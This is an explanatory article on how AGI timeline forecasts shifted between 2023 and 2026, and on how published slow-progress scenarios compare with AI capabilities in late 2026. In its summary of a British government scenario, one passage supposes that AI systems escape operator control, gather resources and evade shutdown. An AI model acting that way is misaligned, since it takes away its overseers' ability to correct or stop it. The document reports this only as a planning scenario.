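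The rule applies to probabilities and averages, but not to medians. Before the new model came out, the forecaster in the example saw a 42% chance that it would disappoint, which would move her median to the start of 2045. She saw a 58% chance that it would do better, which would raise her probability for the fast picture to 72% and move her median to early 2031. Weighted by those chances, the two dates average to about the start of 2037, five years later than her median at the time. She could therefore expect her median to slip by five years on average, even though her probability for the fast picture would stay at 60% on average. Moving her median to 2037 in advance would have been a mistake, because she gives AGI no chance of arriving that year.

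## How did forecasters change their dates between 2023 and 2026?

During 2023 and 2024, most people who published several AGI forecasts moved their dates earlier. They moved them later during 2025, and earlier again from January 2026. The AI Futures Project has documented its own changes in unusual detail. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, mainly because it had corrected its model, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier, mainly because AI had improved faster than it expected.

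### The pattern across forecasters

A chart published online in April 2026 followed individual forecasters over time. This avoids a problem with pooled forecasts, whose average can change simply because different people take part. The chart included only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates, stated their uncertainty in some form, and forecast a milestone close to the automation of most purely cognitive work.

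In 2023 and 2024, most of these people moved their dates earlier, though the researcher Tamay Besiroglu was an exception. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their dates moved them earlier, including the person who drew the chart.

The chart shows the direction of these changes more reliably than their size. It uses an admittedly loose definition of AGI that covers both a "superhuman coder" and the automation of 99% of remote work. Someone who switched to a harder milestone between two forecasts would therefore seem to have moved to a later date. The chart also rounds every forecast to one of four dates, and some of its uncertainty ranges are guesses.

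These forecasters also influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Lifland thinks he moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines.

The Metaculus forecast followed the same path after 2024. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that the Metaculus date for "strong" AGI was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later. By 26 July 2026, the site's own list of questions gave October 2032. The expected wait therefore grew from six and a half years to almost eight, then fell to just over six. The July list gave August 2028 for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", so the "Metaculus date for AGI" can differ by about four years depending on which question is quoted.

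### Why dates moved later in 2025

The year began with a burst of optimism about OpenAI's first reasoning models. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who is usually more cautious, said AGI was probably three to five years away.

Wiblin thinks forecasters then changed their minds mainly because they learned how those models had improved. Companies had trained them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, but it mostly didn't. The models got much better at mathematics but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at one AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline because it ruled out one plausible route to very rapid progress.

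The models had also improved because companies let them think for longer before answering, which Wiblin said accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain. Companies could raise thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to raise it to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. Much of the improvement therefore looked like a one-time gain. Scaling up reinforcement learning seemed a poor substitute, since Ord estimated that it might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as pre-training.

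Some older doubts also became more prominent. AI models don't get better at a job over their first few months, the way a new employee does. AI that could do all of a company's software engineering might also speed up its research only modestly, because much of AI research isn't software engineering.

Wiblin wasn't confident in this explanation when he gave it. AI companies have repeatedly scaled up one thing until the gains shrank, then found another to scale up, so forecasters who knew that history had some reason not to lengthen their timelines much. Opinion had already turned by the time he recorded the episode on 29 January 2026.

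### Why dates moved earlier in 2026

In December 2025, many programmers found that they could leave Claude Opus 4.5 to work alone on substantial projects. Karpathy, who had called AI agents "slop" in October, wrote that month that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He had changed his mind about coding tools, but he hadn't necessarily changed his AGI date.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives five reasons for moving his own date earlier:

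- useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed
- AI companies' revenue had grown even faster than he expected
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research
- Mythos had arrived about three months ahead of the trend
- longer thinking time had turned out to be cheaper than he believed in January.

The growth of METR's time horizons didn't change his forecast, because he had expected it. He was unsure what to make of an OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry. AI was still bad at messy real-world work such as running a shop, which suggested a later date.

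Overall, he shortened his timeline by about a year, a change he thinks is typical of people who follow the subject closely. In January he would have been shocked if AI had taken over all AI research in 2027, and he found 2029 or 2030 plausible. By July he would have been shocked only if it happened in 2026, and he found 2028 plausible. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

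His last reason corrects an earlier mistake. In January he had argued that AI was becoming too expensive because it had to think for so long. He partly withdrew this after Redwood Research found that AI's costs had stayed at about 3% of a person's. Some of the shortening in 2026 therefore came from forecasters undoing part of the lengthening of 2025, and treating all of it as news about AI would be double counting.

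### People who moved the other way

Like Todd, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's forecasts may also have moved slightly earlier in 2025, keeping a median of 2032–2033 or perhaps shortening it by a year. AI had become good enough for the International Mathematical Olympiad sooner and more cheaply than the commenter expected, and companies seemed likely to have more compute by 2035. But the commenter also thought that AI's abilities had become more uneven, which made some kinds of early AGI less likely.

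In April 2026, when almost everyone was moving their dates earlier, a forecaster commenting on the AI Futures Project's update moved slightly later. The forecaster first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked their numbers and, without any new evidence, decided their views were close to Lifland's. They admitted that their views weren't very stable.

Some people had lengthened their timelines well before 2025. In *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?*, an older online discussion, one person described founding a company in 2016 to build safe AGI before 2030, then closing it after a couple of years of study. Another cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as a reason.

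### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, an AI company automates coding in early 2027. Its AI then improves itself and becomes superintelligent (much better than the best people at every cognitive task) within about a year.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing *AI 2027* in early 2024. It had slipped to 2028 by publication, but the team kept the story's original date. Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

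The table is based on the medians that the AI Futures Project has published. They are for AGI unless it says otherwise.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 (human–machine parity) | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 (HLMI) | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 (a "point of no return") | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (transformative AI) |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
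| November 2023 | 2027 (99% of remote jobs) | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

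The group roughly inferred the first two figures from the chances Kokotajlo gave for 2040. The April 2026 figures come from subtracting a year and a half, which is how much both men said they had shortened their AGI medians.

Kokotajlo's largest changes came before 2023, and he stayed at 2027 throughout 2023 and 2024. His date appeared to move 20 years earlier in 2020, but part of that change may be because he switched from forecasting AGI to forecasting a point of no return, which could come first. Lifland moved his date 18 years earlier between July 2022 and December 2024. He had badly underestimated AI's scores on the MATH and MMLU tests, and later its scores on RE-Bench. He no longer remembers exactly why he changed his date between 2022 and January 2024, but he thinks GPT-4 was probably one reason.

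In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date to 2028 after Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him that AI would still lack some necessary abilities after mastering the existing tests. He suspected that disappointing results from pre-training had made him more willing to agree. In July, Lifland moved his date later after correcting errors in the group's model and, it seems, after METR found that AI had slowed experienced developers down.

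Kokotajlo expected AGI in a little over three years both in April 2025 and a year later. In between, he moved his date more than two years later and then one and a half years earlier. Over the same year, the gap between his date and Lifland's grew from about three years to about four, although they shared a model and most of their evidence. When a reader pointed out in August that their dates weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

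### The December 2025 model

The group's original model estimated when METR's time horizon would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", a stronger milestone than the automated coder. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as an AI company's whole programming staff would be if every programmer matched the company's best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

With every input set to Lifland's median estimate, the original model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last, or September 2028 if all doublings were equally hard. The replacement model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, gave December 2031. That is about three or five years later, depending on which version of the old model is used. The group broke down the five-year difference as follows.

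| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years later |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year later |
| Research also depends on compute for experiments | about 1 year later |
| New estimates of other quantities, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year later |

The first change corrected two mistakes. The old model didn't account for improvements getting harder to find, so if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research when it was only partway to being a superhuman coder. If a superhuman coder would make research 25 times as fast, the old model assumed that AI halfway there would make it five times as fast, since five is halfway to 25 on a logarithmic scale. A programming error caused half of this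 overestimate.

Only 0.6 years of the five-year change came directly from a measurement, the slower-than-expected growth of METR's 80% time horizon. Even that figure left out how well Opus 4.5 had done on the 50% time horizon. The new date mostly reflected corrections to the old forecasting model rather than AI progress in 2025.

Lifland had suspected that the old model contained mistakes. In April 2025, his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than either version of the model suggested, so his forecast had to change less than the model's did. Kokotajlo felt that the automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the new model. He kept its median and widened the range, giving a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it still wouldn't exist in 2050.

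The new model still depends on a guess about whether doublings of the time horizon will get easier. Lifland argues they must eventually, because AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. He also thinks going from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks. He put the chance that doublings get easier at 45% in the old model and 90% in the new one.

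The size of the effect matters enormously. Suppose that the horizon now takes *a* months to double, and that each doubling takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … = *a* / (1 − *r*)

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5% less time, it needs 80 months, and at 1% it needs 33 years. Yet the first four doublings would take 13.8 months in the 10% case and 14.8 in the 5% case, so more than a year of excellent data could barely distinguish them. (The group's model counts doublings by effective compute instead of months, but the difficulty is the same.)

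Kokotajlo reported that if he assumed all doublings were equally hard, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. If he also used the faster growth seen since 2024, the date moved earlier, to 2030.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a date similar to Lifland's, using eight parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its median for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. This suggests that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the more complicated parts of the larger model. However, both models extend current growth in compute and algorithms, so they aren't independent checks.

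### What the newspapers reported

In January 2026, The Guardian reported on the new model under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, the Daily Mirror, Inc and The Washington Post also covered it.

According to the AI Futures Project, most of these articles compared a new median with the year in *AI 2027*, which was roughly the group's old mode. They also attributed the default date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though it was based on Lifland's estimates. Several wrongly implied that the group had been confident about 2027.

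The choice of comparison makes a large difference to the size of the slip. For Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts, the figures are roughly these.

| Comparison | From | To | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |

The journalists were right that the dates had moved later. The group accepted some of the blame for the confusion, because it hadn't published its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027* and made Kokotajlo's estimates the default on the website.

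### The move back in April 2026

Within three months, both men had reversed much of the change. The AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (Lifland's December post had given mid-2032, so his full move may have been slightly larger.)

New measurements were the main reason for the change. METR had published an improved set of tasks and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The results continued the fast growth since 2024, although Kokotajlo had written in December that progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had also reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

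One of Kokotajlo's changes was a judgement call. He had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling, which could account for roughly a third of the shift in his forecast.

The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that AI would soon automate their work, though it acknowledged that many other researchers expect this to take longer.

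### Three ways to date the automated coder

By August, the AI Futures Project was dissatisfied with relying on time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs or how quickly doublings will get easier. It added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue, and its forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

The group favours the first of these methods. It calls the speed-up "uplift". If programmers work twice as fast with AI, uplift is 2, and without AI it is 1. The simple version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially, so the wait for an automated coder is

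months = *D* × log₂[(*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)]

*U*₀ is uplift today, *U*₁ is the uplift that would correspond to an automated coder, and *D* is the number of months in which uplift's excess over 1 doubles. Kokotajlo estimated that *U*₀ was 2, *U*₁ was 20 and *D* was 5. The excess would then have to double log₂ 19, or about 4.2, times, which would take about 21 months. The table counts from August 2026 and shows how the date changes if one of his estimates is wrong.

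| Estimate changed | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| The excess doubles every 3.6 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Each of these alternatives has some support. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026. The 1.04 comes from METR's second developer trial, which METR thinks underestimated the effect. The 3.6 months comes from Anthropic's surveys, adjusted for Mythos being ahead of the trend. The 32 is the full model's estimate.

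The survey evidence is weak. Uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure came from people chosen because they were among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. By October, staff told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If that figure were taken literally as coding uplift, an automated coder would be less than one doubling away.

One reader questioned whether speed-up is the right thing to measure, because it describes people working with AI, and an automated coder has to work without them. AI could make programmers 20 times as fast and still need a person to catch the mistakes it misses. In the full model, the date depends on when AI can do the whole range of coding tasks, which partly answers this objection. But the group still has to assume how difficult the last few tasks will be.

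For the revenue method, the group estimated how much the leading AI company would be earning when it had just built an automated coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group expects revenue growth to slow from Anthropic's recent tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

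All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, already knowing what they had forecast in April. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before settling his estimates for the full one. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the combined model was overconfident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

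The August update seems to be the group's latest.

### Grading reality against the scenario

The group also has a method that doesn't use its model. It compares events with the predictions in *AI 2027*, estimates how fast they are moving relative to the scenario, and stretches the timetable to match. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90%, depending on which measures the group included and how it combined them, and the group used 75% for its main calculation.

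The calculation counts 21 months from April 2025, when the scenario came out, to the start of 2027, the assumed arrival date of the automated coder. Dividing 21 by the pace gives the number of months the coder would take to arrive at that pace.

| Pace | Months from April 2025 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | January 2027 |
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
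| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |

Stretching only the remaining time gives the same answer. At 75% of the story's pace, the 16 months to August 2026 covered 12 months of the story. The remaining nine months of the story would take another 12 months at that pace.

The method is easy to follow and makes the group check its own predictions, but the pace is hard to measure. In its replies to readers, the AI Futures Project conceded that the first grading was arguably too harsh about uplift. The group had overestimated uplift in early 2025 and later lowered that figure. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about equal to its original estimate for early 2025, so the grading counted almost none of the real progress made during the year.

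The group also graded the scenario's largest error, its prediction of how many Americans would name AI as a leading national problem. Public concern doesn't make AI research faster or slower, and a member of the group later agreed that it should perhaps have left this measure out. Doing so would have given a faster pace and an earlier date.

The rise from 65% to between 70 and 90% doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up. Between the two gradings, the group dropped its mid-2025 predictions about test scores and its late-2025 predictions about compute, and began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. The first grading also stopped at the end of 2025, before Opus 4.6 came out.

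A more basic problem is that progress in the scenario speeds up. It is fast but fairly ordinary in 2025 and 2026, then becomes explosive in 2027, when AI takes over its own development. Reality could match 75% of the ordinary part and never reach the explosive part. This matters more for superintelligence, which comes at the end of the explosive part, than for the automated coder, which comes near the start.

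Some of the story's other predictions were also wrong. By mid-2026, the Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies had weaker security than in the story. The percentage excludes these misses, though they could affect how quickly companies race.

Kokotajlo gave the method little weight. It put the automated coder in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, but he moved his own date only one month earlier because of it. If nobody has built an automated coder by March 2028, progress will have been less than 60% as fast as in the scenario.

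## How do published scenarios describe slow or delayed progress?

Published scenarios use the word "slow" for very different futures. In one set, AI stalls soon after 2025 and is hardly better in 2030. In another, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, and progress slows only after 2028. By the end of 2026, AI had already passed the level described in the first set in software and had many of the abilities described in the second.

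### The OECD's stall and slowdown

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to give governments a range of futures to plan for. In the four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and conclude that the evidence they collected up to October 2025 can't rule out any of them.

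The scenarios rate AI on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. AI scored 2 or 3 on every ability in late 2024. If progress stalls, its scores are the same in 2030. If progress slows, it gains one point by then on each of four abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving and the ability to monitor its own reasoning.

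This scale is coarse, so Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolated METR's time horizons. They started from a horizon of 137 minutes, the length of software tasks that AI completes with 50% success, and assumed it would double every seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | It doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
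| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | It keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The days in the table seem to be 24-hour days, because the figures don't fit the doubling times otherwise. "Two days" is therefore about 48 hours of work, more than an ordinary working week. Hobbs and colleagues call the figures illustrative and the 10% fairly arbitrary. If each doubling were only 3% faster, the accelerating scenario might not arrive until 2034.

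AI progress could stall because larger models and more reasoning training stop producing gains, because companies run short of computing power or data, or because investors pull out. This would resemble the history of passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. In this scenario, people keep finding new uses for AI, but they have to give it detailed instructions and check its work, and it still loses track of what it is doing on long tasks.

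The slowdown scenario compares AI progress to the discovery of antibiotics. Researchers discovered many antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s, then fewer as they ran out of ones their methods could easily find. In this scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do tasks on its own that would take a person hours or days. People still define its tasks and review important decisions, and robots mostly work in controlled places such as warehouses.

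Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons to doubt a complete stall. Researchers will probably find some better algorithms in five years, and larger models would still bring some progress even if the gains were disappointing. A slowdown is easier to defend because it requires only that good ideas become harder to find or that funding becomes scarcer.

According to a note in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD paper also contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. The review's writing team commented on the paper's scenarios, and Hobbs and colleagues interviewed the review's chair, Yoshua Bengio. So if the two documents describe a similar range of futures, that agreement isn't independent confirmation.

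### Two British slow cases

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) contains five scenarios that British officials can use to test their policies. It updates a set from 2023. The scenarios differ in AI's abilities, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces and how well countries cooperate. The office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

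Progress is slow in two of the five scenarios, and both have the lowest score for AI's abilities. Even in these, AI in 2030 outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, supports scientific research, and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant. But it still struggles with open-ended work, rarely has original insights, and retains little of what it learns on the job.

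In the first slow case, Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because companies run into limits in computing power, current model designs and data about specialised work. A fall in AI share prices that year temporarily reduces growth. Many organisations don't trust AI to act alone, and public opposition discourages some uses in healthcare, education and criminal justice. AI adds little to the economy and displaces mostly junior workers in a few occupations.

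In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Companies turn to cheaper models that anyone can download and modify, and these become almost as good as the best private ones. Adoption and layoffs are both higher than in Slow Burn. Criminals and hostile states can remove the models' safeguards, so cyberattacks generally outpace defences. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

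AI is about equally capable in the two scenarios, but Open Frontier is dangerous, while the other is mostly a disappointment. A planner who assumes that slow technical progress means small effects would be badly prepared for Open Frontier.

### Slow adoption instead of slow progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the delay to come mostly from people and organisations. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades. They argue for one view of the future rather than setting out several scenarios, and offer it as an alternative to the view that superintelligence is coming soon. They give no overall probability that their view is right.

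Some published scenarios of slow progress distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits. A hospital might have to test an AI system, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before using it to make decisions, and a better model doesn't remove those requirements. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they reorganised their factories.

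In this future, people would increasingly supervise AI instead of doing the work themselves. AI's abilities could keep improving quickly while its economic effects remained gradual. A forecaster could therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy and still expect high test scores soon. Their view conflicts more directly with *AI 2027*, where AI transforms the world within a few years.

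### Which slow cases has AI already passed?

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario called Plateau, in which AI remains useful but narrow. The scenario gives dates that we can already check. By 2026, a shortage of data limits progress, models still fail at basic reasoning, and American investment stalls. By 2027, the most important advances are in smaller, cheaper models that people run on their own machines.

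The table compares the slow cases with AI in early December 2026.

| Slow case | What slows | What AI can do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues: Progress Stalls | Progress stops soon after 2025 | 4-hour software tasks | Passed in software |
| Hobbs and colleagues: Progress Slows | Gains come more slowly after 2025 | 48-hour software tasks by 2030 | Perhaps reached in software, but not in every ability |
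| Government Office for Science: Slow Burn and Open Frontier | Progress slows after 2028 | Beats experts at software by 2030, but is weak at open-ended work | Many of the abilities exist, and the slowdown is still in the future |
| Centre for Future Generations: Plateau | Data and investment run short by 2026 | Useful but narrow work | Wrong about investment |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Adoption | No fixed limit | Still possible |

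AI passed the OECD's stall level before the paper was published. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was above four hours, though its margin of error extended below that. The Government Office for Science cites a February METR figure of 12 hours, and by May METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours.

It is harder to say whether AI has reached the 48-hour level in Progress Slows, because METR's tasks don't give reliable values beyond 16 hours. Going from 16 to 48 hours takes about 1.6 doublings, so if the horizon kept doubling every four months after May, it reached 48 hours in about November 2026, more than three years earlier than in the scenario.

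Software progress was faster than in any of the four OECD scenarios. Even under the assumptions of the Progress Accelerates scenario, the time horizon would not have reached 16 hours until around the start of 2027. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which explains part of the difference. The larger reason is that the scenarios started from a seven-month doubling time, although horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024.

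AI also advanced quickly in mathematics. In the OECD's stall scenario, AI can do some university-level mathematics in 2030, but an OpenAI model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry by July 2026. That result is closer to the "researcher-level" reasoning in the slow scenario.

But the OECD scenarios cover much more than code and mathematics. In Progress Slows, AI also handles simple dealings with several people at once and does hour-long tasks with a simulated robot arm. METR's software measurements don't cover either ability. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science still described learning from experience as a weakness of current systems, and Wiblin found that AI was bad at messy work such as running a shop. In one OECD variant, AI as a Narrow Tool, AI improves at coding and mathematics but fails to generalise. This fits some of the evidence from 2026, although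 AI in the variant can't string tasks together towards a larger goal, which coding agents now do routinely.

AI progress could still stall after capabilities pass the level at which a scenario had them stalling. If progress stopped next month, the plateau would be higher than the one Hobbs and colleagues described. They make a similar point, giving the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. A planner can still use the stall scenario but should update what AI can do when the stall begins.

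The British slow scenarios need less updating because they are newer. Their most striking prediction is that AI will write nearly all code by 2030, and AI was already writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026. In both scenarios, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, as it does now. Much of the AI capability they describe for 2030 therefore already exists, at least inside leading companies. Nobody can check the predicted slowdown before 2028.

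The Plateau scenario was wrong about American investment, which kept growing quickly. Its claim that models would still fail at basic reasoning is too vague to score, because good models get some simple questions wrong and answer some very hard ones.

So far, the figures on adoption fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. According to the Government Office for Science, only about a quarter of British firms use AI, and less than a third of the employees in those firms do. Individuals have adopted AI much faster, and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected, though a few heavy users can produce a lot of revenue.

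The best evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument comes from AI companies, which can use a new model on the day it is ready. METR thinks Anthropic's recent acceleration came mostly from using AI in its own research. If AI research can speed up before hospitals and banks adopt AI, slow adoption elsewhere may not hold back AI's abilities, though it could still hold back the effects on everyone else.

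### The same future can look slow or fast

LEAP's "slow" scenario for 2030, in which AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take around eight hours, is more advanced than the OECD's stall scenario. In the British scenarios where progress "continues", AI can do most of a remote employee's work by 2029 or 2030. LEAP's median expert, who expects AGI in about 2050, would consider that extremely fast, while Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI is around mid-2029, would consider it roughly on schedule or a little late.

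What the labels mean also depends on when the scenarios were written. Hobbs and colleagues judged progress against 2025, and the Government Office for Science judged it against the first half of 2026. Comparing two scenario sets therefore requires looking past the labels to what AI can do in each scenario, how reliably and by when.

### Scenarios without probabilities

The OECD and British scenario sets describe several plausible futures without ranking them, an approach that the oil company Shell made well known in the 1970s. The Government Office for Science argues that AI involves deep uncertainty, where more data or calculation won't produce a trustworthy probability. Officials can still ask how a policy would perform in each future, and may discover that the policy depends on something they had taken for granted.

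Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument from military planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about how likely it is. They plan for contingencies that are plausible and would matter a great deal, even if they consider them unlikely. By this standard, a scenario with a 5% probability can be worth writing.

The drawback of leaving out probabilities is that readers still need some idea of the odds and will supply their own. The middle case is an obvious choice because it looks like a compromise. Hobbs and colleagues may encourage this. They decline to give probabilities, but report that the experts they consulted expected abilities in line with Progress Slows or Progress Continues, the middle two of their four scenarios. That is useful, but it is close to an informal forecast, and a reader could easily miss that all the experts also thought a wide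 range of other outcomes plausible.

Two of the five British scenarios are slow, but this doesn't mean a slowdown has a 40% chance, because the number of slow scenarios reflects what makes a useful exercise. The office's original method combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gives 32 possible futures. The team discarded the combinations that didn't make sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update rewrote the set and added a more hopeful scenario for balance.

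Unranked scenarios are also very hard to prove wrong. If a set runs from a plateau to superintelligence, almost anything that happens will fall within it. Readers can only check whether particular details were realistic, as with the OECD's four-hour stall.

### One path with dates

*AI 2027* is the best-known example of the other tradition, which describes a single course of events that the writers consider the most likely, or close to it. Because they put dates on events, they have to work out how each one leads to the next. If AI automates coding in a given month, they have to decide how many chips the company has by then, what its rivals know and how the government reacts. In doing so, they may find that a claim that seemed reasonable on its own conflicts with another.

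Dates also let people grade a scenario. *AI 2027* contained enough dated predictions for the AI Futures Project to measure the pace of events against it. Slow Burn describes 2030 in detail but gives few steps on the way there, so nobody can make the same comparison with it.

Readers may take a dated story as a prophecy, as several newspapers did with *AI 2027*. Detail can make this mistake more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned two similar groups of professional forecasters. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union than the other gave to a break for any reason. The more detailed event can't be more likely, because it is one way for a break to happen.

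Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones do. The chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A detailed scenario can be the most likely one and still probably not happen, as long as every other equally detailed scenario is less likely. Similarly, the mode of a forecast can be a year with a small probability.

Like *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues for one future, but like the British and OECD sets, it gives few dates that could show it to be wrong. If AI has changed most workplaces only modestly by 2030, that will fit both their view and the view that very rapid change will come in 2032.

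### What the scenarios leave out

All of the OECD and British scenarios end in 2030, so they have little room for a stall followed by a sudden advance. If progress stopped in 2028 and a new kind of model restarted it in 2032, both sets would include the stall but not the restart. The Government Office for Science mentions this possibility in a short outlook to 2040. It warns that companies would keep looking for new designs during a slowdown, and that a breakthrough, possibly in China, could catch institutions unprepared.

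The apparent plateau of late 2024 was a version of this, but reasoning models ended it within months. A longer pause would be riskier for planners because governments and companies would have time to disband the teams that had been preparing.

Neither set includes a separate scenario for a deliberate slowdown. Hobbs and colleagues list one as a possible cause of their stall and slowdown scenarios, alongside technical limits, but describe the same world whatever the cause. The British scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them. They also assume that regulation and public backlash don't prevent the events they describe.

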